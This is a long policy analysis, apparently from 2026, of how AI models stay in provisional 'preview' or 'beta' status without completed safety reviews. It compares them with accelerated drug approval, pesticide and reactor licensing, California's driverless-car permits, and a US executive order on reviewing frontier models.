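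OpenAI had made a different argument a year earlier, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". A month later, it published some safety scores for the model on a new web page. In both cases, the developer alone decided which releases were different enough to need a review.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software kept a provisional label longer than any other widely used AI system. FSD steers, brakes and makes turns on ordinary streets while the driver watches the road. Tesla gave a beta version to a small group of owners in October 2020, and in November 2022 opened it to every buyer of the software in North America who asked for it. By January 2023 about 400,000 people in the United States and Canada had the beta.

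The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that the beta could drive unsafely around intersections, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane or failing to stop fully at a stop sign. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled 362,758 vehicles in February 2023. The recall was a software update, and the beta continued.

In spring 2024, about three and a half years after the first release, Tesla renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The new name made it clearer than "beta" had that drivers still had to pay attention at all times, but it also removed the suggestion that testing would one day end. Tesla published no finding that the beta had met its goals, and American law did not require one, since a company can sell driver-assistance software without prior approval.

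Regulators continued to question the safety and marketing of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after the company dropped the "beta" label. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in fog, dust or glare, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. Opening these investigations did not amount to a finding of fault. In December 2025, however, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's ruling that Tesla had misled buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". By then FSD had about 1.1 million active customers.

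The count of twelve excludes FSD because it is a different kind of product with different hazards, but by the same definition it also became permanent by default. Tesla updated the same product for years instead of replacing it with one under another name, as a chatbot company would, so there was no natural point to ask whether the trial was over.

### Why labels persist

Companies can earn money from a system before they finish reviewing it. OpenAI began charging $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus in February 2023, while ChatGPT was still a research preview. Tesla raised the price of FSD to $15,000 in 2022, when buyers could get only the beta. Its wider release that autumn let the company book $324 million in revenue it had collected earlier and deferred. Once customers pay for a preview, removing the preview label brings in little extra money and may raise their expectations.

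Large business customers, however, give developers a reason to drop the provisional label. Many won't build on a product without the support and guarantees that come with general availability. A developer that wants their business can call the product finished, which is easier than completing the safety review.

Most previews also have no expiry date. OpenAI gave rough dates for widening access to Deep Research and GPT-5.6, and both left preview within a month. Anthropic set no end date for the computer use beta, which was still a beta after 13 months. Setting a date may help because people then expect the company to meet it or explain why it didn't. But developers are also more willing to name a date when they have nearly finished, so the dates may not be why OpenAI's previews ended sooner.

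Often no one is responsible for finishing the work either. Google promised in its card that a report was "coming soon" but named no one responsible for it, and none of the voluntary commitments assigned a government official to follow up. Journalists and campaigners did so for Gemini and Grok 4. Follow-up on the Pro models came only after an expensive mistake by two outside researchers.

Finally, a newer model can make the old review look pointless. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, its system card included dangerous-capability tests of an earlier version of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the released version was better than the tested one, and that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards. Staff who can either rerun tests on last month's model or start on next month's will usually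 start on the new one, often sensibly. If every team does this every time, the published tests will always describe a slightly different model from the one people are using.

### Whether fast replacement makes permanence rare

A sceptic could argue from this evidence that the worry is misplaced, because few language models last long enough to become permanent in the way a drug or pesticide can. Replacement was the most common outcome in the table and took 63 to 175 days. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API before most companies could have built much on it. It also replaced the model inside Operator after four months (OpenAI, 2025). Two months later it combined Operator and Deep Research in a new product with its own review and stricter safeguards for biology, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

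Individual models are short-lived, with some exceptions. Google Cloud gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a retirement date of 16 October 2026, sixteen months after its general release, and open weights have no retirement date at all. A short-lived model can also be used heavily. A preview with 10 million daily users produces 840 million days of use in 84 days. A beta with 100,000 daily users would need 23 years to reach that total.

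Products last much longer than the models inside them. ChatGPT has run on many models since 2022, and its users have kept their habits, saved conversations and subscriptions throughout. OpenAI introduced it as a temporary demonstration, but the public's access to a chatbot of this kind became permanent. In its later system cards, OpenAI did not reconsider whether to offer one.

Replacing a model can still complete its review if the successor's tests cover whatever the earlier model lacked. Anthropic built classifiers for Fable 5 that provided the safeguards missing from Mythos Preview, and OpenAI partly filled the gap left by GPT-5.4 Pro by testing GPT-5.5 Pro separately. By contrast, o1 replaced a preview whose system card had appeared on the first day with a finished product whose published tests were partly run on something other than that product. Developers could show whether a replacement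 completed the review by listing in each new system card the questions left open in the previous one, with the test that answered each question or the reason it no longer matters.

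## What provisional approvals in other industries show

The US Food and Drug Administration already keeps a public list of the cancer drugs it has approved on incomplete evidence, showing the study that each company must still complete and its original due date. Regulators of pesticides, nuclear reactors and driverless cars have also granted provisional approvals, with very different results.

### Accelerated approval of drugs

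The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. A company seeking ordinary approval must show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. For accelerated approval, it can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. In cancer this is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink, which doctors can measure long before they know whether patients live longer. The company must then complete a confirmatory study, by a date agreed with the FDA, to show that the benefit is real.

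The FDA eventually converts most accelerated approvals to full approval. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers 344 accelerated approvals granted between June 1992 and December 2024. The FDA had converted 189 (55%) to full approval, 45 (13%) had ended in withdrawal, and 110 (32%) were still open. Among approvals with a final outcome, about one in five ended in withdrawal. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), by the consultancy Precision AQ, includes data from a year later and leaves out vaccines and gene therapies. Its results are similar, with 60% converted, 14% withdrawn and 26% still open.

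Few approvals stay open for long. Most of the 110 were less than five years old, and Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation* reports the agency's figure that 6% of products with at least ten years of accelerated approval were still on sale without confirmation. Some of those remain unconfirmed for good reason, such as antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which nobody can test without an outbreak.

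Some provisional approvals remain unsettled for years. In July 2026, FDA's *Ongoing* still listed Folotyn, a lymphoma drug that the agency approved in 2009, and Beleodaq, which it approved for the same disease in 2014. One trial comparing both drugs is supposed to settle both approvals, and Beleodaq's results were originally due in January 2021.

Late confirmatory studies became a political issue after the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, against the advice of its own committee. The inspector general of the US health department then examined the whole programme. In 2022 the inspector general found that 104 drugs had incomplete confirmatory studies and that 35 of those studies had passed their original completion date, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). Medical Economics reports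 that four were more than five years late. CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say* reports that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with late studies between 2018 and 2021.

In the latest count, *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue study requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, and seven were more than a year late. The inspector general's earlier figure of 35 was for drugs rather than requirements, so the fall to 24 is only a rough sign of progress. Even a study that is on time can mean a long wait. The FDA approved Ojemda, a drug for a childhood brain tumour, in April 2024, and the company has until April 2032 to finish its trial.

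### What conversion proves

In a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined whether drugs with confirmed approvals help patients. They followed 46 provisional cancer drug approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. According to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024), the FDA had converted 63% of them (29) to full approval, but only 43% (20) had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory studies. The FDA must therefore have converted at least nine without a benefit shown in those studies.

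The dispute is partly about the meaning of "benefit". Liu and colleagues counted longer survival or better quality of life, whereas the FDA also accepts other evidence, such as a longer time before the cancer grows. Defenders of the agency point out that survival can be misleading, because patients in a trial's comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, which hides some of its effect. This is a fair reason to accept a different measure in some trials, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because such a rule lets a company confirm one surrogate with another.

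The programme has also done a great deal of good. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. But early access also gave some patients drugs that later failed.

### How the FDA withdraws a drug

FDA's *Withdrawn* lists 31 cancer uses that lost accelerated approval, and the dates show how much depends on the regulator's willingness to act. Six withdrawals came by the end of 2013, none in the next six years, and 25 between February 2020 and November 2024. Sixteen of those 25 came before Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022, so the agency had been able to act all along. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years, with a range of 16 months to more than 12 years.

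Precision AQ found that manufacturers withdrew voluntarily in 92% of cases after the FDA recommended it, and only three have ever appealed. Among withdrawals with a published reason, just over half followed a study that failed to confirm a benefit. In another 27%, nobody had done the study.

It is harder to tell whether the FDA has become faster at reaching decisions. Precision AQ puts the average time to full approval at 57 months for drugs given accelerated approval from 1992 to 2014, and 38 months for those from 2015 to 2025. But a drug given accelerated approval in 2023 counts toward the second average only if it received full approval quickly. Slower drugs are still awaiting a decision, and will raise the average if they receive full approval.

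### Makena

The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. In the trial behind the approval, about 37% of the women who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. Later birth was a surrogate for the babies' health, so the company still had to show that the drug made babies healthier.

| Date | Event | Months since the previous event |
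|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | FDA grants accelerated approval | |
| March 2019 | Company announces that the confirmatory study found no benefit | 97 |
| October 2019 | FDA's advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal | 7 |
| October 2020 | FDA proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing | 12 |
| October 2022 | Advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal after the hearing | 24 |
| April 2023 | FDA withdraws approval | 6 |

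The confirmatory study enrolled about 1,700 women. Births before 35 weeks were almost equally common with the drug (11.0%) and the placebo (11.5%), and babies in the drug group were no healthier. The company finished the study 64 months late, according to MedPath's *FDA watchdog report reveals one third of accelerated approval drugs lack confirmatory trial data*.

Provisional approval slowed and partly undermined the study that was meant to justify it. American doctors had begun prescribing the drug as standard treatment, so few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo. The company recruited most of the women in Russia and Ukraine, then argued that the negative result might not apply to Americans, who were at higher risk.

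Makena was on sale for 146 months, and only a fifth of that time came after the FDA proposed removing it. Critics of accelerated approval often cite the 30 months that the removal took, but a study finished on time could have shortened the drug's time on sale by about twice as much as immediate removal would have.

### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require a company to have its confirmatory study under way before approval. It also required companies to report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and gave the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug. In its guidance the FDA treats a study as under way if the company has begun to enrol patients, has set a realistic completion date and is making progress towards it.

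The FDA's own cancer specialists had found evidence for the first of these changes. The Cancer Letter (2022) reports that the median time to confirmation was 3.0 years when a study was already running at the time of approval and 5.0 years when it had not started. An early start explains some of the difference, because recruitment is easier before a drug goes on sale. But companies with a running study may also be better organised or have more promising drugs, and the comparison leaves out drugs whose benefit was never confirmed.

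The FDA has used its new withdrawal procedure in one contested case so far. The manufacturer of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, appealed, and the FDA completed the withdrawal seven months after proposing it, compared with 11 months for Avastin as a breast cancer treatment under the old rules. But in Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*, the FDA's head of cancer drugs, Richard Pazdur, calls the Pepaxto case "arduous" and complains that such fights take reviewers away from other companies' applications.

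The requirement to start confirmatory studies early already has exceptions. In September 2025 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The drug's maker had not yet enrolled anyone in its confirmatory study, and had planned to pay for it with money it could raise only after approval.

### Europe's yearly renewal

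The European Union's nearest equivalent to accelerated approval is the conditional marketing authorisation, which expires after a year unless the European Commission renews it. The company must complete further studies, and every year the European Medicines Agency checks on them and reassesses the drug's risks and benefits. Accelerated approval doesn't expire, so the FDA has to start a procedure to remove a drug.

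Conditional authorisations in the EU must be renewed every year, but the authorities revoked none in the scheme's first ten years, from 2006 to 2016. The EU granted 30 in that period. By the end of it, 11 had become standard authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had given up two for commercial reasons.

Refusing to renew a provisional approval can also be slow. The EU authorised Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2014. In September 2023 the European Medicines Agency advised against another renewal because the company's studies had not confirmed that the drug worked. The company asked for a re-examination, the Commission later sent the question back to the agency, and the authorisation did not end until March 2025.

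Two drugs that the EU and the United States both approved on incomplete evidence left the European market first. The EU revoked its authorisation of the cancer drug Lartruvo in July 2019, about seven months before the United States withdrew its approval. The EU revoked its authorisation of the liver drug Ocaliva in 2024. The FDA refused that year to convert Ocaliva's provisional approval to a full one but left the drug on sale, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2025 at the agency's request. We would expect this pattern if the EU's yearly deadline prompts regulators to look again, though two cases cannot establish a rule.

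### Conditional registration of pesticides

Since 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency has been able to register a pesticide while some of the required test data are missing. For a new active ingredient, the agency must find that using it in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest. The manufacturer must then submit the missing data by a deadline.

For years nobody could tell how often manufacturers submitted the studies that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required as a condition of registering their pesticides. About 11,000 of the more than 16,000 pesticide products on the American market in 2010 had conditional registrations, according to the campaign group Pesticide Action Network. In March 2013 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation, published a critical report that used the insecticide clothianidin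 as one of its main examples. The EPA had registered clothianidin in 2003 and asked for a field study of its effects on bees by the end of 2004. The manufacturer submitted one in 2007, and EPA scientists judged it inadequate in 2010, after farmers had been using the product for seven years.

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in the same year that the number of conditional registrations was unclear. GAO's *Pesticides* explains that the EPA's database did not let staff update a product's status once the manufacturer had supplied everything. Staff had also used "conditional registration" for products that only needed a new label. The figure of 11,000 was therefore too high, but the EPA could not say by how much. *Environmental advocates target possible flaws in EPA pesticide system* (2013) notes that GAO first raised the tracking problem in 1986.

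The EPA replied that poor records had not made any product less safe. In 2014 it published a table of every active ingredient it had first registered conditionally since the 2000 financial year. AgroPages' *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page* (2014) summarises the agency's conclusion that the "vast majority" of manufacturers had submitted their data and that the EPA had finished reviewing the data. EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014) describes how the agency was carrying out the auditors' recommendations, including a uniform way for product managers to record what was due and what had arrived.

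If the EPA was right, most manufacturers kept their promises and the critics' main figure was badly misleading. But the agency drew up its table more than 25 years after the first warning, and only after auditors and campaigners had pressed it to. A regulator needs a record of unmet conditions to find the few that matter.

The EPA can cancel a provisional approval quickly when it has set the terms for doing so in advance. In 2008 it registered the insecticide flubendiamide on condition that the manufacturer, Bayer, would give up the registration if the agency found unreasonable harm to the environment. In January 2016 the EPA reported such harm to small animals that live in streams and asked Bayer to give up the registration. Bayer refused and argued that the condition was unlawful, but the agency's appeals board upheld cancellation in July. Because Bayer had accepted the condition in advance,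 the hearing did not have to settle the whole scientific dispute.

### Provisional licences for nuclear reactors

The longest delays were in nuclear power. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission let some new reactors start on limited-term provisional operating licences while it gathered operating experience and settled the remaining design questions. The owner was then supposed to apply for a full-term licence.

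Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, received its provisional licence in April 1969, and its owner applied to convert it in March 1972. NRC's *Issuance of Full-Term Operating License DPR-16 Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station* (1991) is dated 2 July 1991, more than 19 years after the application. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, had taken over licensing in 1975.) Other plants waited nearly as long:

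| Reactor | Provisional licence | Full-term licence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | 1969 | 1991 | 22 |
| Dresden 2, Illinois | 1969 | 1991 | 21 |
| Palisades, Michigan | 1971 | 1991 | 20 |
| Ginna, New York | 1969 | 1984 | 15 |

The owners had complied with the rules by applying. Under American administrative law, a licence does not expire while the agency is considering a timely application to replace it, so the plants could lawfully run for as long as the NRC took to decide. Safety standards had changed in the meantime, and in 1977 the NRC began the Systematic Evaluation Program, which compared the designs of older plants with newer requirements. It put off converting the licences until that work was further along. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 then gave the staff much more to do.

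The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the full-term operating license for Oyster Creek* eventually found that the plant could keep running without endangering the public. The NRC did not refuse any of the four reactors a full-term licence. Those decisions may well have been correct, because the older plants had been through years of inspections and modifications. But refusing Oyster Creek one in 1991 would have closed a plant that had supplied electricity for two decades. By then, more than half of the full licence's 40-year term had also passed, because the NRC counted it from the start of construction in 1964.

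Oyster Creek shows that an end date alone does not guarantee that a provisional approval will end. Its licence had an end date, but the law suspended it as soon as the owner filed a form. After that, only the NRC could end the provisional period, and it had no deadline for doing so.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits for self-driving cars: testing with a safety driver, testing with nobody at the wheel, and deployment to the public. A company also needs permission from another state agency to carry paying passengers. At each step, evidence is missing on how the cars behave with less supervision, and the company must report on crashes and its operations.

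Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had reached the last step by 2023. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). On 24 October the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The agency set no time limit on a suspension, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

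As well as citing danger, the DMV accused Cruise of withholding full details of the collision, and in particular of not showing officials the video of the dragging, according to KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco*. Cruise denied this at the time. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with the national road safety regulator.

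The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the collision, while Makena was withdrawn 49 months after its failed study. The DMV could stop the cars before hearing objections, but the FDA had to leave Makena on sale while its manufacturer argued. Cruise had five days to appeal, according to *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*, and instead halted its driverless service across the United States.

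The DMV also had milder measures available. NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reports that in August, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the DMV halved the company's 300-car driverless fleet in the city. The October order left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so the company went back a step rather than starting again. It never returned to driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

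In November 2021 the DMV also suspended the driverless testing permit of another company, Pony.ai, about three weeks after one of its cars ran into a traffic island. Nobody else was involved in the crash.

### Why some provisional approvals end

The main results can be set side by side. "Delivered" means that the regulator received the missing evidence and accepted it.

| Approval | Missing at the start | Delivered | Withdrawn | Time to withdrawal |
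|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated drug approval | Proof that patients benefit | 55% by the end of 2024 | 13% | Median of 3.8 years for cancer drugs |
| EU conditional authorisation | Full evidence of benefit and safety | 11 of 30 in the first ten years | Two of 30, for commercial reasons | More than ten years for Translarna |
| US conditional pesticide registration | Some of the required test data | Most new active ingredients, according to the EPA | No reliable count | Eight years for flubendiamide, six months after the EPA asked |
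| US provisional reactor licence | Answers to remaining design questions | All four reactors above, after 15 to 22 years | None of the four | Not applicable |
| California driverless permits | Experience with less supervision | Continuous reports, incomplete from Cruise | At least two suspensions | About three weeks after each crash |

An expiry date helps if approval lapses when nobody acts. Europe's yearly renewal at least forces a decision, whereas Oyster Creek's expiry date had no effect once its owner had applied. A regulator that wants the date to have force has to say in advance what happens if either the developer or the regulator misses it.

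Makena is the best argument for beginning the confirmatory study before approval, because a comparison group is hard to recruit once everyone can have the product, and some questions can't be studied at all after launch. The FDA's figures of three and five years also support starting early.

Someone also has to record what a company must still do after a provisional approval. Dardouri and DiStefano could count late drug studies because the FDA publishes each requirement with its original due date. In 2013, neither outsiders nor the EPA could have done the same for pesticides. A published list does not ensure that a company finishes its studies, as Folotyn shows, but it lets people see a delay without a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

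A quick withdrawal procedure matters even if the regulator rarely uses it. Drug manufacturers nearly always withdraw a product when asked, and a company that knows it would lose a dispute in seven months has less reason to refuse than one that can expect to sell the drug for another 30 months. The flubendiamide and Cruise cases were faster because the companies had accepted in advance that they might have to stop. A fast procedure could remove a safe product by mistake, so an appeal should follow soon after the suspension.

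Withdrawal is also easier when few people depend on the product. Cruise's passengers, for example, could take a taxi instead. By contrast, in 2025 the FDA abruptly demanded that the maker of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, stop shipping it after several patients had died. Families campaigned for its return, and the agency soon allowed treatment again for patients who could still walk. People may rely on a product less even before it is withdrawn if they hear about bad results. Craven (2025) reports in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* that doctors prescribed several cancer drugs less once a confirmatory study had failed.

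These cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. California, for example, had a fast procedure, a small fleet and a crash on video all at once. But in the two cases with the worst delays, Makena and Oyster Creek, both stayed in use for as long as the missing work took, so the company or the regulator could be late without immediate consequences for itself.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

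Drugs stay on the market for decades, so a three-year study is still useful when it ends. The AI previews that newer models replaced lasted between 63 and 175 days, so a confirmatory study on the FDA's timetable would describe a model that hardly anyone still used. AI studies would have to be due within weeks, or the requirement would have to carry over to the next model in the same product. Tesla's driving software is closer to the drug case because it kept its beta label for about three and a half years.

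Drug regulators may argue about surrogate measures, but they also have a clear goal to confirm: nearly everyone agrees that a cancer drug should help people live longer or better. AI reviewers have many surrogates, such as scores on hacking exercises, but no agreed endpoint to check them against. Nobody has established how much real harm follows from a given score. Medical researchers accept lower cholesterol as a sign of fewer heart attacks because many trials measured both. A comparable record for AI would require developers to publish test scores and incidents in the same form over many models.

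Even with those trials to draw on, drug regulators have accepted weak surrogates. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe the 2016 approval of Exondys 51, another treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Important FDA staff thought a benefit was reasonably likely only if patients had at least 10% of the normal level of a muscle protein. The drug produced less than 1%, and the agency approved it anyway. The manufacturer still sells it, although the confirmatory study is late. AI reviewers have less evidence to draw on and should expect the same pressure to accept whatever the tests happen to measure.

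Another difference is that drug studies mostly measure benefits to patients who want to get better, while AI reviewers often have to consider how criminals might misuse a model. Researchers can't randomly assign criminals to two groups and compare the results, so some questions about a model's safeguards will never have a confirmatory study like those done for drugs.

The drug figures also don't show that AI developers are unusually reluctant to withdraw their products. None of the twelve AI releases counted earlier was withdrawn without a successor, compared with 13% of accelerated approvals. But if the true rate for AI were also 13%, a random sample of twelve would contain no withdrawals nearly one time in five.

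California's permits are the closest match for a hosted AI model, because the company runs the software itself and can stop it within hours. The state could widen or narrow Cruise's permission in steps, as a developer can with a preview. But crashes happen in public and leave an injured person, a damaged car and often a video, while the evidence that someone used a chatbot to plan a break-in is mainly in the developer's own logs. A regulator copying California's rules would therefore need access to those logs, or at least a penalty for hiding what they contain.

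## Who decides when the provisional period ends

California's motor vehicle department decides when a company may test driverless cars on public roads and when it may deploy them. No American agency has equivalent power over AI models. Developers usually decide when a review is complete, although since June 2026 the US government has had a say in some releases.

A developer knows its system best and can act fastest, but it loses money with every week of delay. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive on the company's plan to push for mandatory evaluations: "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." A government can enforce a refusal and may have secret intelligence about likely attackers. But officials can also favour companies they like, or hold a model back because nobody will blame them for being careful.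 An independent body would have less at stake, but someone has to fund it, give it access to the model and make its verdict binding.

Whoever decides also needs published criteria for ending the provisional period. Without them, a developer cannot know what work remains, and outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was sound or a favour to the developer.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models.

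A review starts when a developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this after consulting other officials. The threshold is classified, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

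Just Security points out that the order's 30-day review comes before the trusted-partner stage, not directly before public release as news reports often described it, and that the order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage lasts. A covered model could in principle stay with the government and a few companies indefinitely. The order also does not define a trusted partner or set a standard for passing the review.

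Section 3 ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore refuse to take part, or release its model on the 31st day whatever officials have found. According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed a licence without authority from Congress anyway.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By then, OpenAI had already begun working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small set of government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict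 a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the approval process consisted of OpenAI sharing names and the government giving feedback. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

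OpenAI complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, but it objected in public. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman called the restriction "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned an open launch.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. According to Quartz, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. He said the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director took part. He also confirmed that talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI were continuing. If the government became a part-owner, it would profit from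 the releases it was reviewing.

A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing rest entirely with the companies.

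The official's statement was legally correct, but it is hard to reconcile with how the people involved behaved. OpenAI wanted an open launch on 26 June but did not hold one. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Outsiders know when the preview ended but can't tell why, because the administration announced no test result that would end it.

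### A framework nobody outside can read

An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the framework by its August deadline, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies (Forlini, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers.

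What the public knows comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports these points:

| Subject | Reported content |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of which the framework clearly defines |
| Open models | Excluded, with a statement that the framework does not restrict them after release |
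| Timing | Officials want models as close to public release as possible |
| Security during the 30 days | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Reviewers | Various administration officials, with no single agency in charge |

The limits on employees' access are the most unusual part. Nolan points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) that earlier proposals often overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models.

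Leaving out open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall their weights after release. There are practical reasons for the exemption. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that open models did not yet match the best American ones, and a voluntary American review would be unlikely to reach Chinese developers. But neither reason would apply to an American open model as capable as the best ones.

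The order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework itself (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Classifying the threshold has some justification, since a developer that knew it could train a model to score just below it. That does not justify keeping the review's steps, its deadlines and the names of the responsible officials secret too.

In September, 28 groups from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that the government may have to withhold some parts. The signatories also feared that rules known only to the largest companies would entrench those companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller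 and open-source developers out of the briefings. In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration about industry influence on the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

### Whether the review is a licence

Critics with quite different politics say the arrangement is licensing in practice. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "de facto involuntary licensing" and argued that not even the administration seemed to know what a company had to do to satisfy it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

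*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives the fullest version of the argument. It concedes that no single step created a licence and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it argues that after the government had forced one company's models off the market, every other company had reason to treat a government request as an order. It gives a hypothetical example of abuse in which the White House makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee.

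Strictly speaking, this is not licensing, because companies can still legally release a model without permission. But the critics are right that companies are under pressure to get permission anyway. OpenAI gave up 13 days of general sales, while Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 19 days after customers had started using it, so a company might reasonably prefer to wait. We can't tell how much that comparison influenced OpenAI, which had been working with officials before the suspension and had its own reasons to want their goodwill.

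A real licence would in some ways be better for both developers and the public. A developer could read the criteria, expect an answer by a set date and appeal against a refusal. The public would benefit because a refusal would bind the company, whereas compliance now depends on how much the company fears the government. In August, five Democratic senators asked for much of this in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), including the criteria for lifting a restriction and how the government would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models.

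Anthropic has offered a partial answer to the question about jailbreaks. It proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Officials and companies could then at least argue about the same scores. Anthropic also promised the government early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

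### From Astra to December

The next prominent test was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had delayed in August because of its hacking ability. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He said the review was voluntary but that OpenAI "of course did it."

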